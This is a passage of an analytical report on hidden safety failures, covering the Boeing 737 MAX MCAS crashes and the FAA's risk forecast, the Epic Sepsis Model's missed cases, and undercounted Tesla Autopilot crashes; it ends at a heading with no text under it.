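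Boeing noted the test result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, one written after the FAA certified the aircraft. The company told the House committee that it could find no record of sharing the result with the FAA. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer for the MAX, said he learned of it only while preparing for his interview with the committee in May 2020. He added that he had always known such a fault would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene.

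The test pilot's slow response in the simulator contradicted the four-second assumption, though a single response can't show how often airline crews would fail. Boeing could have tested more crews on the same fault, with the false warnings that a failed sensor would also set off in a real cockpit. Sumwalt reported that Boeing's hazard assessment did not adequately account for how those warnings would affect pilots.

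In June 2016, a Boeing employee asked colleagues what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. An engineer replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was wrong. The next day, another engineer asked whether a test pilot's trouble with repeated MCAS activations was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, except that a pilot could fight MCAS "and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", which is close to what happened on Lion Air 610.

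Boeing's formal analysis had the same gaps. In a presentation to the FAA in December 2018, the company acknowledged that it had identified a false reading from a single sensor as a possible failure but had relied on engineering judgment instead of analyzing it. It had finished the failure analysis before making MCAS more powerful and had not redone it. It had also judged repeated activation no worse than a single one. Boeing concluded that none of this broke FAA rules, and the FAA concluded the same in a draft review in February 2019.

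The MAX was supposed to alert pilots whenever its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error made the alert work only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display. It was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and told neither the FAA nor its customers until after the first crash. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it would have pointed crews and mechanics to the faulty part.

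### The flight of 28 October 2018

The Lion Air aircraft had recently received a replacement left angle-of-attack sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Nobody noticed the error before the sensor went into service. Indonesia's investigators could not establish whether the mechanics who installed it had tested it properly. The FAA said the existing test would have caught the error.

On 28 October, the day before the crash, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right throughout the flight. At liftoff, the captain's control column began to shake, the warning for an approaching stall, and it kept shaking until landing. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew countered this with the trim switches, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

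The aircraft had trimmed itself nose down several times before the crew noticed. The captain moved two cutout switches that disconnect the electric motor from the stabilizer, and the movement stopped. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again and the crew adjusted the trim by hand for the rest of the flight.

The captain had found the faulty function and the remedy, in effect by experiment, without knowing that MCAS existed. But even this crew did not recognize the problem as quickly as Boeing had assumed pilots would. They survived because they kept correcting the trim until they understood what was happening.

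After landing, the captain told an engineer that the airspeed and altitude readings had disagreed and that a warning light had come on for the system that adjusts the feel of the controls. He left out the most important facts, that the control column had shaken for the whole flight and that the crew had stopped a runaway stabilizer by cutting its power. Overnight, engineers worked on the systems behind the problems he had reported, and the aircraft went back into service with the faulty sensor still in place. The captain could not have reported that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, because the alert for this did not appear.

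This flight was a precursor in the strict sense because it involved the same aircraft, sensor and software as the crash the next morning. If the crew had written "runaway stabilizer, flew with electric trim off" in the log, the engineers would have had a strong reason to ground the aircraft, and the next crew would have known which switches to use.

The next crew got the same false reading without that information. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from running, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each push with the trim switches until the last few, which they did not fully reverse. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

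### A directive that did not name MCAS

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin, and the next day the FAA issued an emergency directive. Both told pilots that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down movements and that they should follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabilizer, but neither mentioned MCAS.

The FAA had named MCAS in a draft and then removed the name. It later explained that a term absent from the pilots' manuals could confuse them in an emergency, and that recognizing a runaway stabilizer mattered more than diagnosing MCAS. This reasoning has some merit, because pilots had stopped the problem on 28 October with the two cutout switches, without diagnosing MCAS. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed in written answers to the House committee. She argued that a faulty sensor produces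 very different signs from the runaway stabilizer that pilots train for, and that a long list of possible symptoms does not help them tell the two apart.

On 10 November, after many requests from airlines, Boeing sent them a description of MCAS, and most MAX pilots learned for the first time that it existed. At a recorded meeting on 27 November, American Airlines pilots told Boeing officials that the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". One official answered that the trained pilot was part of the system, and that Boeing had certified the two working together. He expected a software fix in about six weeks.

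### Fifteen crashes over the life of the fleet

On 3 December 2018, the FAA finished a risk analysis of the MAX using its standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. The FAA assumed that pilots knew about the directive but that Boeing did not fix the software. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the analysis predicted 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of a fleet that the FAA expected to reach 4,800 aircraft.

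A result above 0.02 required the FAA to issue at least a directive. The agency had already issued one, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

The crash rate implied by the forecast depends on how long the fleet flies. The House committee gives 30 years, and The Columbian gives 30 to 40. The table below uses 30 years and, as a more generous case, 45. It also includes a fleet that takes decades to reach 4,800 aircraft. That fleet flies fewer aircraft-years, so the same 15.4 crashes imply a higher rate.

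| Case | Aircraft-years | Fatal crashes per aircraft-year |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, 4,800 aircraft for 45 years | 216,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Forecast, 4,800 aircraft for 30 years | 144,000 | 1 in 9,400 |
| Forecast, steady growth from 0 to 4,800 over 30 years | 72,000 | 1 in 4,700 |
| Actual, two crashes by 10 March 2019 | about 280 | 1 in 140 |

The last row adds the roughly 110 aircraft-years between the crashes to the 170 before the first. The actual crash rate was about 30 to 100 times the forecast rate. Two crashes are too few to give a precise rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,200 aircraft-years. But even the lowest rate in that range is at least four times the forecast.

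The first crash arguably should not count, since it prompted the analysis and happened before the directive. The forecast implied a chance of about 1% to 2% that another MAX would crash by 10 March, the date of the second crash, and about 2% to 5% that one would crash before July 2019, when the FAA expected the fix. These figures help explain why officials thought they could wait. They are lower than the committee's summary of one crash every two years suggests because that rate is an average over the life of the fleet, which was still small in December 2018.

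Even so, the forecast crash rate was far above the FAA's usual target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, 15.4 crashes would be about 36 per billion hours.

### The assumption about crews

The forecast assumed that only 1 crew in 100 would fail to handle an MCAS fault. If the FAA multiplied the number of faults by this share, the forecast of 15.4 crashes implies about 1,540 faults over the life of the fleet, or one every 47 to 140 aircraft-years, depending on the row of the table. In about 280 aircraft-years, the fleet had false MCAS activations on three flights, or one every 94 aircraft-years. Two separate sensor failures caused them, or one every 140 aircraft-years. So the implied fault rate was about right, and the error was in the share of crews expected to fail.

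Two of the three crews crashed. The forecast of 15 crashes was based on 1 crew in 100 failing, and at that rate the chance of at least two failures in three flights would be about 3 in 10,000. At a failure rate of two-thirds, the forecast would have been about 1,000 crashes. Three flights are too few to establish the true rate, but even a 10% failure rate would have raised the forecast to 154 crashes.

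Some MAX pilots might have met an MCAS fault, recovered and never reported it in a recognizable way, as nearly happened on 28 October. But if the 1% assumption were right, two crashes would imply about 200 faults, and so nearly 200 unrecognized recoveries in less than two years, which is hard to believe. After the crashes, the press linked other MAX pilots' complaints of unexpected nose drops to MCAS. Those links need checking, because MCAS could not run with the autopilot on or the flaps extended.

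The 1% figure appears to have been a judgment, not a measurement. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he settled on the same figure for a different analysis after asking several FAA pilots how often crews would respond badly to a failure and getting widely varying answers. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review that Congress ordered after the crashes, found that the methodology did not fully account for uncertainty in its results. FAA managers declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the reviewers.

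Boeing had not told the FAA about the 2012 simulator result, so the agency apparently lacked evidence about crews that Boeing had. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee that he had not known about the result and was not familiar with the details of the risk analysis. On 14 February 2019, after the agency's own analysts had forecast about 15 more crashes, he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off".

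### How the FAA and Boeing defended the decision

Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after both crashes, told the December 2019 hearing that the agency had taken "immediate aggressive action" (Aerospace America, 2019). In its written answers, the FAA said that the analysis was only one of the tools it used to make decisions. It had issued the directive and decided to require a software change before the analysis was finished.

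Dickson also told the hearing that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time. But the FAA stated in its written answers that it knew after the crash that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. Dickson was right that the full cause had not been established, since the formal investigation took a year, but the FAA knew enough to see that the same failure could happen on any MAX.

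Boeing told FlightGlobal that its risk analysis "was consistent with the FAA's conclusions" and that both organizations had followed the established process. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the two analyses had estimated crew performance independently, but Boeing did not say whether they had.

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the crashes, bringing the fleet at risk to 387. In January 2019 it proposed that pilots moving to the MAX learn about MCAS only by reading. On 1 March the FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned that the training might not be enough.

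### Ethiopian Airlines 302 and the grounding

On 10 March 2019, shortly after the Ethiopian flight took off, the reading from its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. The captain's control column shook, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly corrected it. He fully countered the second push, but the aircraft was still out of balance. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently moved them, as the checklist required.

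On the Lion Air flight of 28 October, those switches had solved the problem. They stop MCAS from moving the stabilizer further but do not reverse the movement it has already made, and the Ethiopian aircraft still had too much nose-down trim. It crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA had relied on the checklist to protect the fleet until the software was ready, but this crew got as far as the cutout switches and still lost the aircraft.

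The next day, the FAA told other regulators in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) that it had no data from which to draw conclusions. By 12 March, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening Daniel Elwell, the acting head of the FAA, said that the agency's review of data from airlines and pilots "shows no systemic performance issues and provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

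A single airline's data was unlikely to reveal the hazard. The 387 aircraft belonged to 59 operators, an average of about seven each. If an MCAS fault occurred about once every 94 aircraft-years, a typical operator would see one about every 14 years, and its other flights would look normal.

Even before anyone knew why the Ethiopian flight had crashed, the two crashes indicated that the MAX was very probably more dangerous than the previous 737. ProgramBusiness cites industry officials' estimate of roughly two fatal crashes per million flights for the MAX, though the fleet's size suggests fewer flights and so a higher rate. If the MAX had been as safe as the previous 737, the chance of two or more crashes by then would have been about 1 in 200 on the officials' figure, or 1 in 800 assuming five flights a day. The FAA, however, wanted evidence linking the crashes before it would stop flights.

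That evidence arrived within a day. Analysts had been working on satellite tracking data from the Ethiopian flight since 11 March. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed FAA officials the overlaid traces of the two flights, which were similar. Investigators at the crash site had also found the part that moves the flaps. It was in the retracted position, so MCAS could have been active. Bahrami told Elwell they needed to ground the fleet, and the FAA did so that afternoon. FlightGlobal reported that a second risk analysis, finished on 12 March, supported the decision.

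The FAA did not clear the MAX to return to service until November 2020. The new software compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and always leaves the pilots enough control to hold the nose up. Boeing also made the sensor-disagreement alert work on every MAX. The FAA now required that safe flight after a stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly pilots carried out a procedure.

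Investigators still disagreed about the second crash. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, blamed MCAS and attributed the false sensor reading to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off the sensor. It also argued that the report paid too little attention to the crew's actions. Only the Ethiopian explanation would mean that Boeing built the aircraft with an electrical defect, but under either one, MCAS acted on a single sensor that could fail without warning.

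## A hospital sepsis alert whose missed cases went uncounted

The Epic Sepsis Model is software that warns hospital staff when a patient seems to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When it missed a patient, nothing appeared on anyone's screen, so its failures were harder to see than the two 737 MAX crashes. The model's maker, the American company Epic Systems, also supplies the electronic records that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before researchers published a large independent test in June 2021, in which it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

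### How the model scored patients

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs resemble those of other conditions. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan doctor who worked on the 2021 test, said, "when it's unfolding, it's often unclear whether a patient has sepsis or not".

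The first version of the model was a formula that weighted facts from a patient's electronic record, including antibiotic orders, and converted the total into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculated the score about every 15 minutes. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert to staff, and Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. Epic built the formula from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

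### Why years of use showed no failures

When the model gives a low score to a patient who is developing sepsis, a doctor usually notices anyway and starts treatment. The chart then records the sepsis and the antibiotics, but nobody has a reason to write down that the software should have warned them. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that in 85% of the sepsis cases it examined, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Their skill hid the model's misses, much as the protective circuits on the Therac-20 had hidden its faulty code.

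If the doctor also caught the sepsis late, the patient got sicker, but sepsis often kills people in hospitals that have no alert. As with heart attacks among people taking Vioxx, the background rate was high enough to hide any extra harm.

Staff saw the alerts that sounded. A correct one would have raised their confidence in the model, and a false one could have seemed merely cautious. To find the missed cases, someone had to start with the patients who turned out to have sepsis and check the scores the model had given them beforehand. Hospitals commonly adopted such tools without doing this check. Epic had done its own check and shared the results with customers, but the 2021 researchers complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents", in a passage that McKnight's Senior Living quoted.

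### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's medical center between December 2018 and October 2019. They excluded stays in which the alert could have reached staff, so that doctors' reactions to it could not change the outcome. They identified sepsis from federal criteria and diagnosis codes and counted an alert if the score reached 6. The full table can be calculated from their published totals.

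| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 (alert) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, an average of more than five a day. Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught about 460 cases, and the model caught only about 1.8 times as many. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 5% of the others.

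Wong and colleagues also measured how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from those without, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model scored a randomly chosen stay with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen stay without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's own information sheet reported 0.76 to 0.83. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* misinterpreted the result to mean that the model identified people at risk 63% of the time, which is nearly double the share of sepsis cases it actually caught.

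In many of the 1,709 missed cases, the patient got prompt treatment because a doctor had recognized the illness, so the figure is not a count of injured patients. The researchers did not measure whether the model affected survival. The hazard was that staff might relax about patients the alert had not flagged, or stop paying attention to it after too many false alarms, as the Therac-25's operators had learned to ignore its pauses. The evidence that the model gave little useful warning is much stronger than the evidence that it hurt people.

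### How much Epic's reply explains

In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic told Jercich that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration". Epic said they had picked a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first.

The choice of threshold explains none of the difference in AUC, because AUC covers every possible threshold. A higher threshold would have cut false alarms but missed more than 67% of the cases. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range. Tuning could not have helped much either. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the first version had fixed weights, so a hospital could change the alert threshold but not how the model ranked patients.

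Epic had a stronger argument when it pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. An alert might have helped these patients. They made up 7% of the sepsis cases, and finding each one would have required checking about 38 flagged patients.

The strongest explanation for the gap is that Epic and the Michigan team measured different things. According to Singh, Epic counted patients whose bills mentioned sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and only the scores from before a patient met those criteria. Kamran and colleagues later showed how much timing matters by evaluating the same model at the same hospital in three ways, using 77,582 stays, 3,766 of which involved sepsis.

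| Scores that count | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first relevant test or treatment order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUC is 0.25 lower in the middle row than in the top row, which is more than the whole gap between Epic's figures and the 2021 result. Timing could therefore explain the entire gap, but Epic may not have counted scores as late as discharge, so the actual effect of timing is unknown. Singh himself said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis. But a warning is of little use once the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis, so the lower figures are the ones that matter to a hospital.

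### Alerts that followed the doctors' own orders

Even the middle row flatters the model. A typical sequence shows why.

1. A doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture, a test for lactate (a substance that builds up when organs lack oxygen) and antibiotics.
2. The orders enter the electronic record, which supplies the model's inputs.
3. The score rises past the threshold and the alert sounds.
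4. Some time later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis.
5. An evaluator compares the alert with the criteria and counts a correct early prediction.

The model's prediction was based on a judgment the doctor had already made. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. When doctors ordered antibiotics, the median order came 55 minutes before the patient met the sepsis criteria, so an alert could come after the order and still look early.

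When Kamran and colleagues counted only the scores from before any such order, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than chance. Some of that fall is expected, because prediction is harder for any model earlier in a stay, when there is less information. To estimate how much, they built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. By this rough measure, more than half of the Epic model's drop came from the difficulty of predicting earlier, and the rest is consistent with its reliance on clinicians.

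Other hospitals had similar results. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues studied two Texas emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) and found that the model caught 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window, with a median warning time of zero minutes. EHRIntelligence reported that when researchers tried the higher thresholds of 8 to 10, clinicians had acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score got that high. Epic had told TechTarget that the model could identify patients up to four hours before clinicians did.

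Some results were better than others. Published AUCs for the first version range from 0.47 to 0.83, partly because evaluators used different cutoffs and definitions, and partly because hospitals differ. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, and a good alert would have been most useful at those hospitals.

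### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It replaced the single formula with many small decision trees whose results add up to a score. Epic trained it to predict a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals could adjust it using data from their own past patients. The inputs still included medication records.

In February 2026, Wong, Currey and colleagues published the largest independent test of the new version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, with the old version running silently for comparison. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures, while the old version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did better than the old one on every measure at every site.

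It also passed most of the test that the first version had failed. When the researchers moved the cutoff back to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases the model caught, its score crossed the threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted.

The alerts remained a burden. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of the cases it could score. The model cannot give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria in that hour without one. The last column of the table adds those patients back to the total.

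| Health system | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded | Share of all sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

At that setting, the second version still failed to flag about half of sepsis cases in advance. The score needed to reach 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a threshold copied from another hospital could be badly wrong. A smaller evaluation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, reported an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one.

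Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan test.

### What it took to find out

The 2021 study used scores that already existed, and the researchers had only to pull the data, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). They needed no new patients, treatments or equipment. The harder parts were getting access to the records, choosing a defensible definition of sepsis and finding staff who could do the analysis. The method starts with patients' outcomes and looks back at the alerts, and its results can mislead unless the evaluator discards every score from after the doctors began to act.

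The problem could also have been found with far fewer than 38,455 stays. Michigan had about eight sepsis cases a day, so collecting 100 would have taken less than two weeks. If the model had flagged 33 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would have run from about 24% to 43%, enough to show that it was missing more than half. A hospital a tenth of the size would have needed about four months. Any one hospital could have found the missed cases in its own files, unlike the extra heart attacks on Vioxx.

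Such an audit still misses some cases. The 2026 study counted patients as having sepsis only if a doctor eventually ordered a culture and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody suspected were counted as not having it. An alert can also prompt the orders that later confirm it, though the researchers found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version went live. To find the cases that both the doctors and the software missed, other doctors would have to read a sample of charts, including those of patients with no recorded sepsis. That is slow and expensive, and the researchers did not attempt it.

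## Tesla Autopilot: crashes missing from the carmaker's own data

Tesla publishes a crash rate for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, based on data that its cars send to the company. For the third quarter of 2025 it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles on Autopilot, against a US average of one every 702,000 miles, according to Hareyan's *Tesla’s New Safety Report Shows How Many Times Autopilot Is Safer*. Drivers had died while using Autopilot, so its operating record was never strictly clean, but readers can infer from the published figure, as they would from a clean record, that the system is safe because few crashes were recorded. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, found that Tesla did not know about every crash.

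### How Tesla counts crashes

Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. The same is true of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that also works on city streets.

After a serious crash, a Tesla sends an alert to the company. According to the method quoted in InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021*, Tesla counts every crash in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed. It attributes the crash to Autopilot even if the system switched off up to five seconds before impact. This rule is sensible because Autopilot's record would otherwise omit crashes in which it switched off just before impact.

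### What the figure would need to be a safety record

Miles per crash is a fair measure of Autopilot's safety only if Tesla knows about every crash, or at least the same share of crashes as the source of the US average. The roads, cars and drivers must also be comparable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers have one crash per million miles on highways and three per million on other roads, and that they drive equally far on each, for an average of two per million. A system that made no difference, but that people used only on highways, would have one crash per million miles and look twice as safe. Drivers can also take over when the road gets difficult, which moves the hardest miles into the comparison group.

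The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023) lists crash rates from the data in Tesla's 2022 report. Teslas had 0.18 crashes per million miles on Autopilot, mostly on highways, and 0.68 when driven with neither Autopilot nor FSD, against 1.53 for the average US vehicle. Autopilot therefore looks 8.5 times as safe as the average vehicle, but Teslas driven without either system already look more than twice as safe. Autopilot cannot explain that part of the difference, but newer cars, different drivers and a different way of counting crashes could.

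### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

In January 2017 NHTSA closed an early investigation of Autopilot without finding a defect trend (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Closes Investigation into Tesla AutoPilot Crash*, 2017). It opened a later investigation after Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the scenes of other incidents, expanded it in June 2022 as EA22002, and closed it on 25 April 2024.

NHTSA investigators reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. They set aside about half, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). The remaining 467 fell into three groups.

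| Pattern | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path | 211 |
| The car left the road after losing grip, for example on a wet surface | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |

At least 13 of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. For 109 frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, long enough for a car at 70 miles per hour to travel more than 500 feet. Most drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet they had satisfied Tesla's checks on driver attention, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

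NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. It said this led to a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The investigators based this conclusion on how each crash happened, not on a crash rate, so they did not need to know how many miles people had driven or how many crashes they had missed.

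Both the investigators and Tesla had missed some crashes. The investigators lacked the data to reach a finding in 131 cases, four of them fatal, out of 956. For the 510 most recent crashes, they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions.

### Why crashes went missing

A crash alert reaches Tesla only if the car has a mobile signal and its antenna survives the impact. The crash itself can disable the antenna, much as the Therac-25's overdoses saturated its dose monitors. NHTSA found that even severe crashes could go unreported for this reason, and it identified Autopilot crashes for which Tesla had received no alert.

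Mild crashes are missing for a different reason. Tesla received data mostly for crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device, which uses a small explosive charge. Examples are airbags, seat-belt tensioners and the part of the hood that lifts to protect a pedestrian. NHTSA found from national data that airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes police recorded in 2021.

If Tesla learns of a share $d$ of crashes, the published number of miles per crash is the true number divided by $d$. At $d = 18\%$, the published number is 5.6 times the true one. The share $d$ is the detection probability in the corrected rule of three. The table shows the effect on invented crash counts, with 100 million miles in each row.

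| Case | Crashes that happened | Crashes recorded | Apparent miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, police records | 100 | 100 | 1.0 million |
| Autopilot, half as many crashes | 50 | 9 | 11.1 million |
| Autopilot, as many crashes | 100 | 18 | 5.6 million |
| Autopilot, twice as many crashes | 200 | 36 | 2.8 million |

In the last row, a system with twice the crash rate of human drivers appears almost three times as safe.

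The real distortion is probably smaller, because the 18% is an average over all roads and crashes at highway speed presumably set off airbags more often. Applying the 18% to the US average in Tesla's 2022 data gives about 0.28 airbag crashes per million miles, which reduces Autopilot's advantage from 8.5 times to about 1.5 times. But the same correction makes Teslas driven without Autopilot or FSD about 2.5 times worse than average, which is hard to believe of fairly new cars. The correction goes too far because Tesla's count includes more than airbag crashes, and the national rate may count a two-car collision only once. Before adjusting for highway driving, the true advantage is likely between 1.5 and 8.5 times.

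Missing crashes make Tesla's published safety advantage for Autopilot unreliable, but none of this evidence shows that Autopilot is worse than human driving. Autopilot could still have a smaller advantage. NHTSA's review does not answer the question either, because it covered only crashes that happened and could not count any that Autopilot prevented.

Incomplete reporting by other carmakers can also make Tesla look worse. By June 2022, Tesla had filed 273, or about 70%, of the driver-assistance crash reports that carmakers must send to NHTSA, according to The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver Assist Systems* (2022). Most competitors had no crash alerts comparable to Tesla's and learned of crashes mainly when customers filed claims. NHTSA thought this did not fully explain the difference, but it declined to rank carmakers by their report counts.

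### Tesla's defense and the recall

Tesla defended its threshold in its 2020 impact report, saying that counting deployments catches nearly every crash above about 12 miles per hour. It said government databases miss up to half of crashes because police do not investigate most minor ones. It also said that in more than 35% of Autopilot crashes, another vehicle hit the Tesla from behind. The point about police records is fair, but it concerns mostly minor crashes, which Tesla's own count leaves out too.

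By 2026, Tesla had changed the comparison and was estimating the US average from crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, which are closer in severity to the ones it counts. It acknowledged that its estimates had limitations but called the benefit of FSD "clear and undeniable". Its main evidence is a comparison with Teslas that people drive themselves, since both groups send data through the same system. This is a better argument than the national comparison because $d$ cancels out of the ratio if Tesla misses the same share of crashes in both groups. Separating highways from other roads also helps, though drivers still choose when to switch FSD on.

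In January 2023 Tesla also revised its past figures, removing events without a deployment, crashes it had counted twice and faulty mileage records, InsideEVs reported. A study in *Traffic Safety Research* found that the revisions heavily affected the figures for miles driven without active safety features, according to its abstract, which The Autopian reprinted. Tesla may have had good reason for each correction, but outsiders cannot check them without the underlying crash counts and mileage.

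On 12 December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, all those in the US with Autopilot. It conceded that the system's controls might not be enough to stop drivers misusing it. The remedy was a software update that added warnings and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, according to Teslarati. On the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the remedy worked. Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Transport Topics that Tesla had attempted "the least possible remedy" (*NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*).

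### Crash reports that arrived months late

Since 2021 a federal order has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance within one or five days of learning about them. On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of its reports concerned crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. According to the opening notice (NHTSA, 2025), Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

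The deadline runs from when the company learns of a crash, so a late report can mean that Tesla kept quiet or that it did not know. To find out which, NHTSA asked in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, dated 10 October 2025, when Tesla first learned of each of about 120 crashes. It also asked for a history of system outages, and about data sources that "were not identifying incidents as intended" and faulty communication modules in the cars. In a September version, NHTSA had also mentioned allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes that the company never reported. Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025, and NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion by late 2026.

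One of Tesla's late reports concerned a fatal crash on 28 November 2023 involving a car running FSD. The company reported it on 27 June 2024, seven months later, and the next day began work on an update to the software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is impaired. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, although NHTSA did not say so.

### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

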